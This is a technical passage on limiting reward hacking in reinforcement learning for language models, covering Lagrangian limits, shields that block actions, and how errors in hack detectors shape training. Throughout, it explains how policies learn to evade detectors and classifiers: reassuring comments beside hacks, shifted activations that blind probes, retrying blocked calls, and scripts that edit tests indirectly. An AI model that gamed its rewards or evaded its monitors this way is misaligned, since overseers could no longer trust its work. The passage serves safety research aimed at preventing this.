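| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Gate (the score as reward) | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Limits, normalized together | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Limits, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

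The gate, which sets the reward to zero for any violation, made the model drive further but lowered its overall score, even though it was trained on that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute the lower score to the learning signal lost when the reward is zero. Training with limits on violations worked better, but the best version still left the drivable area in 7.2% of real test scenes, against a limit of 1%. Similarly, a limit enforced on one set of prompts during training may not hold on another.

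Girgis and colleagues also trained models on grade-school math, rewarding short answers and treating correctness as one of the constraints. At seven billion parameters, 88.7% of answers were correct with separate normalization and 73.1% without it. They acknowledge that separate normalization has a drawback, because the result is no longer the original Lagrangian. The break-even weight of 0.81 therefore doesn't predict where λ will settle under their method.

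### Fixed penalties and held-out tests

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do away with the adaptive multiplier. They keep λ fixed but apply the penalty only to the part of the average cost above the limit:

maximize *R*(π) − λ × max(*C*(π) − *d*, 0)

In effect, this is an additive penalty that applies only when the flag rate exceeds *d*. They prove that a large enough λ bounds the violation. The best policy under this objective must score at least as high, after its penalty is subtracted, as the best policy that respects the limit, which incurs no penalty. The first policy's penalty therefore can't be larger than the extra task reward it collects. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the flag rate exceeds the limit by at most 1/λ.

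Keeping the excess below one percentage point would take a λ of 100 by this formula. The running example needs far less, since any fixed weight above 0.81 makes hacking unprofitable as soon as the flag rate passes the limit. Pandit and colleagues also chose a moderate λ by experiment. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat *Safe RLHF* about 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. But they had also replaced the cost model, so we can't tell from these results whether the fixed penalty helped.

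Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a policy can appear to satisfy a limit because of luck in the sampled prompts. During training, they apply the limit to the average cost plus a margin for sampling error. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

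Suppose the test limits the flag rate to 12% and the detector flags 11% of held-out attempts. The policy fails with 1,000 attempts, because the 95% upper bound on its flag rate is about 12.6%, but passes with 4,000, because the bound falls to about 11.8%. The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, so harm that the cost model misses doesn't count against the policy.

### Oscillation

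Hacking can rise and fall repeatedly because the multiplier λ takes time to adjust to the flag rate, and the policy takes time to adjust to λ. λ can keep rising after it passes the break-even weight, because hacks are still common, and keep falling after it drops below that weight, because hacks are still rare.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple pair of updates. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of the policy and the multiplier from the solution, and update both at once:

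*x* ← *x* + α*y*  
*y* ← *y* − α*x*

The point (*x*, *y*) circles the solution, and each step multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and by about 64% in 100 steps. In problems of this kind, theory guarantees only that the average over all steps approaches the solution. This guarantee is of little use to a developer who deploys the last policy rather than an average of all of them. If training stops when hacking is at a peak, the last policy can hack more than the limit allows.

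Li, Ju and Shroff damp the rotation with an *optimistic* update. At each step, the algorithm predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then goes back and updates each against the predicted value of the other. They prove that the last policy converges to the solution if training can choose any probabilities for the answers. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close to the solution, with a remaining error that depends on sampling noise and on what the network can represent.

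Liu and colleagues instead update the worst-case parameters (here, the multiplier) several times before each policy update. They prove that this reaches a point where no small change to the policy helps, and they saw consistent behavior in a language-model safety task. Their proof assumes an objective that curves in those parameters, so it does not cover a plain Lagrangian, which is linear in λ.

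Li, Ju and Shroff also assume *Slater's condition*, a standard assumption in this field that some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. With a hack detector, an unhelpful policy can easily meet this condition, because a policy that gives up on every problem and submits harmless wrong answers may never be flagged.

### What a limit on flags guarantees

A developer wants to limit hacks, but training can limit only flags. If a share *h* of attempts are hacks and the rest are honest, the flag rate is *ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*. Requiring this to be at most *d* and solving for *h* gives

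*h* ≤ (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

as long as *t* is above *f*. The table applies this to a limit of 12%.

| Detection rate *t* | False-alarm rate *f* | Highest possible hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | none: honest work alone breaks the limit |

In the fifth row, a policy that hacks in every attempt has a flag rate of exactly 12%, so the limit rules out nothing. This matters because *t* tends to fall during training. A penalty stops the hacks that the detector catches, but the policy can still learn the others, as Ward and colleagues found. The flag rate stays the same throughout, so a developer who watches only the flag rate and λ can't distinguish a policy with 2.5% hacks and a good detector from one with 10% hacks and a detector that has become much worse.

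The guarantee also weakens when there are fewer false alarms than expected, as the second row shows, because each missing false alarm leaves room for a flagged hack. If the developer knows only that *t* is at least 0.9, the safe assumption is *f* = 0, and the bound becomes *d*/*t*, or 13.3%. The bound also rises if the model gives up on some attempts. If a fifth of attempts are harmless wrong answers that never draw a flag, the 2.5% bound in the first row becomes 5%.

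In the last row, the limit is too strict. An honest policy has a flag rate of 13%, so honesty alone doesn't meet the limit, and λ keeps rising until the policy reduces its flags another way. The policy can give up on about one attempt in thirteen. It loses the least reward by giving up on problems it rarely solves, but it then stops learning on them. It can also evade the detector, and the incentive to do so is stronger when the detector's signal dominates the reward, as Wong and colleagues found.

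Such a mistake is easy to make. The standard probe's false-alarm rate on coding answers was nearly double the intended 5%, so a developer who trusted the intended rate and set a limit of 7% would have punished honest work throughout training. Pandit and colleagues found a much larger error when they tested the *Safe RLHF* cost model on 1,000 answers from the model trained in that system. The cost model passed only 94 answers as safe, while people judged at least 714 to be safe, including 86 of those 94. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at least 88%, although Dai and colleagues had measured its accuracy at about 85% or better on their own test data. Pandit and colleagues' test set contains many harmless answers with alarming words such as "lock picking", which seem to have triggered the cost model.

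Sampling noise makes a tight limit even harder to enforce. In a batch of 256 attempts, the standard error of a 12% flag rate is about two percentage points, as large as the gap between the 10% false-alarm rate and the 12% limit. Averaging over 20 batches reduces the error to about half a point but makes λ respond more slowly.

### How an average can hide violations

A policy can satisfy an average limit while misbehaving often on some prompts. Suppose a model never solves 10% of its problems and solves the others often enough that hacking them isn't worth the penalty. If it chooses only between honest work and the hack, it will do all the hacking the limit allows on the hard problems, where hacking adds the most reward. An overall hack rate of 2.5% then means that 25% of the attempts on those problems are hacks. The flag rate is 12%, exactly at the limit, so λ doesn't change.

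Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

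One proposal is to replace each answer's cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging, so that all safe answers count as 0 and can't offset unsafe ones. The number of unsafe answers fell during training with this rule.

That works for a graded cost with negative values, but it has no effect on flags, which are already 0 or 1. The limit can't be zero flags, because honest work triggers false alarms and λ would never stop rising. Pandit and colleagues limit the average rather than every single answer, because they expect a per-answer limit to make training brittle, since the worst violation would drive the updates.

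One compromise is to set separate flag-rate limits for groups of prompts, such as easy and hard problems, each with its own multiplier, since the Lagrangian allows any number of constraints. In the example, a limit of 12% on the hard problems alone would cut the hack rate there from 25% to 2.5%. The developer would need to know the false-alarm rate for each group, and each estimate would be based on fewer attempts. With 26 hard problems in a batch of 256 attempts, the standard error of their flag rate is more than six percentage points, so updating their multiplier from an equally precise estimate would take about ten times as many batches.

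## Blocking actions with a shield

A *shield* checks each action before it runs and blocks the ones it classes as unsafe. Penalties, vetoes and limits on the average flag rate change how an attempt affects training only after the attempt ends, which is too late if the agent has already deleted a database or attacked someone else's server.

The idea comes from control engineering, where researchers had already attached shields to programs that must never break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it into reinforcement learning. The paper's shield is a small program that a computer derives from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. It must enforce the rule during and after training, and it may interfere only when an action could lead to a violation.

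### Two shields on a small grid

Suppose an agent has to cross a grid whose bottom row is lava, and it is standing one row above the lava. When it moves left or right along this row, it slips into the lava 10% of the time. It never slips when it moves up, and the higher rows are safe.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the *risk* of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Moving right has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, because after a successful move the agent can go up. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold.

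| Action | Risk | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| Left or right | 0.1 | blocked | allowed |
| Down | 1 | blocked | blocked |

A *pre-shield* acts before the policy chooses an action. It looks up the agent's position, lists the actions allowed there, and sets the probability of every other action to zero. At a threshold of 0.05, the policy can only move up.

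A *post-shield* checks each action after the policy chooses it. If the action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield runs a fallback instead. The fallback can be the safest available action, the allowed action with the highest estimated reward, or a fixed action such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest having the policy rank several actions, so that the shield can run the highest-ranked safe one.

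A pre-shield needs a training algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm. If no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows only the least risky ones.

They tested pre-shields on a similar grid, where the agent slips with probability 0.1, earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for touching lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents rarely touched the lava and earned high rewards early in training. Without a shield, agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training despite the penalty. The results are averages over five runs.

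Setting the strictest threshold can reduce the task reward. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone could fly between two buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour, which lowered its final reward.

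A threshold on each action also doesn't limit the total risk. In the lava example, a threshold of 0.10 allows the agent to move right, and to do so again each time it survives. Over four such moves, the agent has a 34% chance of falling in. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem with a four-step example. They accept it because shields that take past risks into account tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

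### Which action gets the credit

A shield keeps the agent out of the lava regardless of what the policy has learned. Whether the policy also learns to avoid the lava depends on how training treats the blocked action.

Suppose that without a shield, the policy would move right with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2, and the threshold is 0.05. A pre-shield allows only "up", which then has probability 1. No update can raise that probability, so training at this position doesn't change the underlying preference. If the developer removes the shield, the agent moves right 80% of the time, unless training at other positions has shifted its preference.

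With a post-shield that falls back on "up", the developer has three options:

- **Credit the proposed action with the result.** "Right" then earns exactly what "up" earns, because the agent moves up in both cases. On average, training favors neither, and the preference for "right" remains.
- **Credit the executed action.** Training learns how good "up" is and nothing directly about "right". The policy may come to prefer "up" if it leads to a good result, but it never learns that "right" is dangerous.
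- **Penalize the blocked proposal.** Only this option directly discourages the policy from proposing "right".

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the first and third options, and in both the policy also learns from the executed action. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training either way. With the first option, an optimal policy can still propose unsafe actions, and even with the third, the policy isn't guaranteed to have stopped proposing them. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, because otherwise the policy learns a false link between actions and rewards. They add that a shield can also subtract reward for risky actions. Many algorithms assume that the policy chose the actions they learn from, which isn't true when a shield replaces them. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections can bias the learning signal.

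A policy can depend on the shield even when training works correctly. If the shield's rules don't change, the shield and the environment together act like a new environment in which the unsafe action doesn't exist. The best policy for that new environment may be a bad one for the original environment.

### What a guarantee requires

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. After each switch, its valve has to stay in position for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to two liters flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the next three seconds could add six liters.

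At 93 liters no violation has occurred yet, so the shield has to account for what could happen next. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The game for the tank has 602 states. The method finds every state from which the agent can still avoid a violation, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to another such state.

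The guarantee has two requirements. The first is a precise safety rule whose violations happen at a definite moment, such as "the tank never overflows". "The drone eventually arrives" doesn't qualify, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet still could.

The second is a model of everything the environment might do that affects safety. The model can ignore everything else, which keeps it small, but the shield won't protect against a real danger that the model leaves out. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

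### Shields that learn their model

Several papers from 2026 relax the second requirement. The simplest approach is to estimate the probabilities from data and treat the estimates as exact. This is unsafe with little data. If an action causes no accident in ten trials, its estimated risk is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the interval extends only to 0.4%.

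In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build the shield for the worst probabilities within such intervals. They tested it on two variants of each of three simulated tasks, using 10 to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward when data was scarce, and with too few samples a robust shield sometimes could not be constructed. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, averaged over three seeds, so the experiment could easily have missed rare violations.

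Their shield also prevents small risks from adding up by tracking a *violation budget*. Suppose the agent above the lava starts with a budget of 0.1. Moving right gives it a 10% chance of falling in, which uses up the whole budget: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If it survives, its remaining budget is zero, so the shield blocks a second move to the right.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data during training instead. They assume the developer knows which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely those outcomes are. Their algorithm updates its estimates and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally allows a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. They repeated each run 100 times.

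In one task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the learned shield, but the shield also cut its average reward from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the policy was about as safe and its average reward was 19.9, so more than half of the loss came from not having those probabilities.

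How far the shield looks ahead can matter even more. In another task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it was never unsafe.

A learned shield can also keep an agent stuck with an unsafe policy. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it there because less explored routes looked even riskier. To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action 5% of the time. The shield therefore doesn't fully protect training, which would be unacceptable if a single violation were a disaster.

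In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do without a full model by shielding *options*, which are sequences of actions such as "drive to the next intersection". They start with a rule-based program that estimates how safe each step is, and train a *safety critic* to predict the probability that the whole option will be safe. This catches dangers that build up over several steps, since ten steps that are each 99% safe are only about 90% safe together.

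Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by its estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the policy gives two actions a 50% probability each, and their estimated safety is 90% and 10%, the shield changes their probabilities to 90% and 10%. The shield therefore blocks an action completely only if the action's estimated safety is zero.

The tests used a simulated city where the agent must reach a goal without entering a military zone or driving into pedestrians near a school. Over ten seeds, an option-level shield with a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 87% compared with unshielded options, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian penalty. With a critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero. A shield that looked only one step ahead also had few violations on this map, but its agent never learned to reach the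 goal. On a smaller map, where the agent sometimes repeated its previous move by accident, agents with either kind of shield reached the goal, and the option-level shield with a critic that learned during training had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield. The rules and sensors in these tests were perfect, so the results don't show how well the method works with a detector that makes mistakes.

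### Tool calls and fallible classifiers

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, such as commands to edit a file or open a web page. Nobody can list every state of a computer with internet access, so developers can't calculate the risk of a tool call as they can for a move on a grid. The experiments above all used small simulated worlds, so applying their results to language-model agents is an inference.

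Precise rules about single actions carry over best. "Never write to the test directory" is a proper safety rule, and enforcing it needs no probabilities. The firewall in *LEGO-RL* is a shield of this kind. However, checking only the text of each call doesn't predict the call's later effects. An agent could write an innocent-looking script that edits the tests when it runs, and neither the call that writes it nor the call that runs it would mention the test directory. File permissions are safer because they block the edit itself, whichever command causes it.

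For vaguer rules, such as "don't try to escape the sandbox", the shield is usually a classifier, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. Checking every action also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly blocks 1% of honest calls, and its errors are independent, about 40% of honest attempts that make 50 calls will have at least one blocked.

The reward then depends heavily on what happens after a block. In Anthropic's evaluations, the classifier ends the task. If a training attempt that ends this way gets zero reward, the shield gives the same reward as a binary gate. With false blocks in 40% of honest attempts, a policy with a solve rate *q* of 0.35 would get an average reward of only 0.21 from honest work.

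The alternative is to return an error message and let the agent continue. A false alarm then costs little, but so does trying to cheat. Suppose the policy tries a hack first and works honestly if the shield blocks it. Ignoring false alarms, it earns

(1 − *t*) + *tq*

where *t* is the share of hacks that the shield blocks. Working honestly from the start earns *q*. Trying the hack first earns more by (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*), which is above zero unless the shield is perfect or the policy always solves the task. With *t* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.35, trying the hack first earns 0.415 and honest work earns 0.35. Training would therefore reinforce attempts to cheat even though the shield stops nine out of ten. The agent can also try again after each block, and if the classifier's errors are independent, ten tries get a hack through 65% of the time.

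A small penalty λ for each block removes this incentive. Honest work earns more when

λ > (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*) / *t*

In the example, the minimum penalty is 0.07 with a shield and 0.72 without one. A blocked hack has already lost its reward, so the penalty only has to offset the few hacks that get through. A smaller penalty also does less harm to honest work. At 0.1 per block, an honest attempt with 50 calls and a 1% false-alarm rate per call loses 0.05 on average. But the penalty also gives the policy another reason to evade the classifier.

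GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an agent that proposes a hack, receives an error message and then solves the task honestly also becomes more likely to propose the hack again. By default, GRPO therefore takes the first option from the lava example, crediting the proposed action with the result. If four of 16 attempts in a group solve the task, one of them after a blocked call, the tokens of that call would get an advantage of +1.73. With a penalty of 0.1, they would still get +1.55, compared with +1.79 for the three clean solutions, so the penalty discourages such proposals only on average, over many groups.

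A developer could instead leave the tokens of blocked calls out of the update. As with screening, training then neither reinforces nor discourages the proposal, so the agent may keep proposing the hack while the shield blocks it. If other people will run the model without the classifier, the developer should test it in a sandbox with the classifier switched off.

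## How detector errors change what the model learns

The formulas for penalties, gates and vetoes describe a detector by two fixed numbers, *t* and *f*, and assume that its mistakes fall at random. Real detectors break these assumptions in three ways. Their scores may not match probabilities, their error rates may shift on new data, and their mistakes may follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

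### Scores, thresholds and patterns

A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are hacks. There is no particular reason to expect a judge that picks a whole number from 0 to 10 to be calibrated.

Changing the scale of a detector's scores affects training under some rules for combining them with the task reward, but not others. Suppose one detector scores every hack at 0.6 and every honest attempt at 0.2, and another gives the squares of those scores, 0.36 and 0.04. Squaring preserves the ranking of attempts, so a developer who lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.16 gets the same flags. A fixed penalty, a binary gate, a veto and screening therefore all work as before.

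Squaring the scores does change the graded rules. At a solve rate of 0.35, a graded penalty needs a weight between 1.63 and 1.75 with the original scores and between 2.03 and 8.75 with the squared scores, so the weight is much easier to set. Squaring hurts the soft gate, which needs a solve rate above 0.50 with the original scores but above 0.67 with the squared ones. A calibrated score therefore isn't automatically the best one to train on.

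The second fault, shifting error rates, affects every rule that uses a threshold. Wong and colleagues set the loose threshold of their coding probe to give 10% false alarms on the probe's validation data. It gave 40% on held-out coding answers, and at the start of one training run it flagged about 60% of answers, none of which were hacks. Detection rates shift too. In their biography environment, a probe caught 68% of hacks in tests before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. If its false-alarm rate stayed at the measured 32%, *J* fell from 0.36 to about −0.02. Screening would then have discarded honest biographies slightly more often than hacked ones, which may explain why it helped so little there.

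A developer can correct the false-alarm rate by counting flags in the first 15 or 20 training steps, when hacks are usually rare, and resetting the detector's threshold. Measuring the detection rate still requires examples of hacks.

Rescaling or changing the threshold does not fix errors that follow a pattern. For example, a judge might catch every hack that comes without an explanation but miss every hack that comes with a long one. Its measured detection rate is an average over the mix of hacks in the test set, and the policy can produce a different mix.

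| Fault | Rules it harms | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores don't match probabilities | graded penalties and soft gates | rescale the scores on labeled attempts |
| Error rates shift | all rules that use flags, especially a limit on the flag rate; graded rules if average scores move | reset the threshold on the policy's own answers |
| Errors follow a pattern | all of them | change the detector |

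### Most early flags are wrong

If a share *h* of attempts are hacks, the share of flags that are correct, called the *precision*, is

*ht* / [*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

The detector from the running example has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. When 1% of attempts are hacks, its precision is 0.009/0.108, or about 8%. Precision rises to 50% when 10% of attempts are hacks and to 90% when 50% are.

The share of attempts that are hacks also affects calibration. If a developer calibrates a detector on a data set that is half hacks, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an attempt is a hack are nine to one. At the start of training, when 1% of attempts are hacks, the same score means odds of one to eleven, or a probability of about 8%.

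The hack rate doesn't affect the break-even penalty, but it does affect which attempts are penalized. In a batch of 256 attempts with 1% hacks, the example detector flags about two hacks and 25 honest attempts, so early in training the policy learns about the detector almost entirely from false alarms.

If the false alarms are random, the policy learns nothing in particular from them. If they follow a pattern, the policy can learn to avoid them, which can damage the detector before any hacking occurs. This happened in the run where the loose probe initially flagged 60% of answers. Hacking never broke out, and the flag rate fell to nearly zero over 400 steps. The answers looked normal, but the policy's activations had shifted. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks from other runs, it detected 48% of them, down from 89%.

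This change barely affects *J*. It was 0.48 when the probe caught 88% of hacks and flagged 40% of honest answers, and it is still about 0.48 if the probe now catches 48% of hacks and flags almost no honest answers. But the solve rate that a binary gate needs has risen from 0.20 to about 0.52.

Gupta and Joshi list an open disagreement over whether developers should choose graders for precision or for *J*. *J* seems the better guide for setting a penalty, since precision changes with the hack rate and the break-even weight doesn't. Precision matters more when someone acts on each flag separately, for example by reviewing it or ending the task.

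### Random errors weaken the signal

Most research on reward errors concerns task checkers, the programs or judges that decide whether an answer is correct. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, regardless of anything else about the answer. The average reward is then *a* for a correct answer and *b* for a wrong one, which we can write as

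average reward = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong)

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant *b* and leaves the true signal multiplied by *a* − *b*, the checker's *J*. Dividing by the spread σ of the rewards then makes a correct answer's advantage exceed a wrong one's by *J*/σ on average, in the large-group approximation that Rad and colleagues use.

They conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its direction, as long as *J* is positive. At *J* = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps. At *J* = 0, the model should drift, and below 0, training should make it worse.

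To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
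| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results in every row go in the predicted direction. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. In theory, noisy runs with a KL penalty shouldn't catch up, because training settles at a mix of correct and wrong answers that depends on *J*.

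The two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ because of the division by the spread. At the starting solve rate, in groups of eight, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about 0.75 on average when the checker only rejects too much, and by about 0.60 when it only accepts too much. (Late in training the theory favors the checker that accepts too much, but these runs ended long before that.)

Other experiments broadly support the claim that models can learn despite random errors. In the runs that Gupta and Joshi collected, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a math benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may understate the harm from random errors.

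### From task checkers to misbehavior detectors

Applying these results to a misbehavior detector swaps the names of the errors. A checker's "false positive", a wrong answer it accepts, corresponds to a hack the detector misses, and its "false negative", a correct answer it rejects, corresponds to a false alarm. *J* stays the same, since (1 − *f*) − (1 − *t*) = *t* − *f*. The two rows with *J* = 0.3 therefore suggest that missed hacks do more damage than false alarms.

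One conclusion does not carry over. A noisy checker supplies the whole reward, so shrinking the signal only slows training. A detector's penalty has to overcome a task reward that pulls the other way, and the detector's errors don't shrink that pull. Under a fixed penalty, the average lead of honest work over hacking is

λ*J* − (1 − *q*)

With λ = 1 and *q* = 0.35, the lead is 0.35 for a perfect detector, but it falls to zero at *J* = 0.65 and is negative below that. So random detector errors can change the outcome of training as well as its speed, unless the developer raises λ to compensate.

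### Errors that the policy can trigger

Patterned errors can do far more damage than random ones, even if they are rare at first. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. Before training, both models in the table solved at most about a fifth of the problems.

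| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B solves | OLMo3-7B solves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

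The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently with each one. The models put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound reasoning. Soon almost every answer earned full reward, so the rewards in each group were equal and learning stalled. With "python", the models began writing Python-like code and making up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that gets the arithmetic wrong.

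Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. It is negative if those answers are worse than the rest. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers and found that a trigger's initial frequency also matters. The triggers "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and accuracy ended at 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy ended at 89%, because the trigger disappeared from the model's answers before the model could exploit it.

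The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. Checkers that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the right one, either too high or too low, led to worse results than checkers that accepted close answers on both sides, even though they let through half the range of errors. The difference was especially large for OLMo. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote the word "python" during training, so using that word as a trigger had no effect on it.

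For a hack detector, the counterpart of "python" is any feature that stops it from flagging an answer, such as a reassuring comment next to the hack. A developer might measure a low miss rate because few hacks have that feature yet, but the hacks that spread next will be the ones that have it.

Patterned false alarms are usually less serious, because the policy can avoid the feature that triggers them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A hack detector that flags every answer with a print statement would similarly teach a policy to stop printing, which does little harm unless people wanted the printed output.

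An unreliable trigger was much less harmful. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, the models ignored it. Average reward doesn't explain why they ignored it, since an answer with the trigger earned at least 0.5 and an ordinary answer initially earned about 0.2. Perhaps the models got better at solving the arithmetic before use of the trigger could spread. If the same holds for detectors, alternating between several with different blind spots could help, since no single trick would work every time.

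Using a perfect checker on some steps also helped. Checking one step in ten overcame most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required checking every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer with a slow, accurate detector could use it in the same way, though a model can't combine a hack with honest work as it can a trigger word like "Certainly".

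### Simulated detectors against real ones

Wong and colleagues studied this question in hack detection by training against both real and simulated detectors. The table lists how well each detector performed before training and the smallest λ at which honest work earns more reward than hacking when the solve rate is 0.35. Every training run used λ = 1.

| Detector | Accuracy | *J* | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
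| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Simulated, 50% | 50% | 0 | none is enough |
| Probe, standard threshold | 76% | 0.41 | 1.57 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 86% | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 85% | 0.63 | 1.04 |

Among the simulated detectors, higher accuracy led to better coding after training, as the formulas predict. The real detectors led to worse coding than this trend would predict from their accuracy. The simulated detector with 70% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as the Qwen judge, but the judge was easy to match because most of its runs ended in hacking.

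The comparison between the two judges shows the same effect without simulation. GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge had almost identical detection and false-alarm rates before training, but models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen. GLM, the more capable model, lost less accuracy as the policy changed. A good *J* before training therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will stay accurate, but *J* is still useful for ruling detectors out. If the required λ is impossibly high when errors are random, patterned errors are unlikely to help.

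### Where to set the threshold

Wong and colleagues advise developers to favor high recall, even if it causes many false alarms. This advice can be checked against the formulas using their probe's three thresholds. In the table, the first number in each pair is the λ above which honest work beats hacking, and the second is the λ above which giving up with an unflagged wrong answer beats honest work. A penalty works only if the first number is smaller than the second.

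| Threshold | *t* | *f* | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.35 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.13 | 0.008 | 6.6 / 25 | 5.3 / 44 | 4.1 / 63 |
| Standard | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 3.6 | 1.2 / 5.2 |
| Loose | 0.88 | 0.397 | 1.7 / 0.5 | 1.3 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 1.3 |

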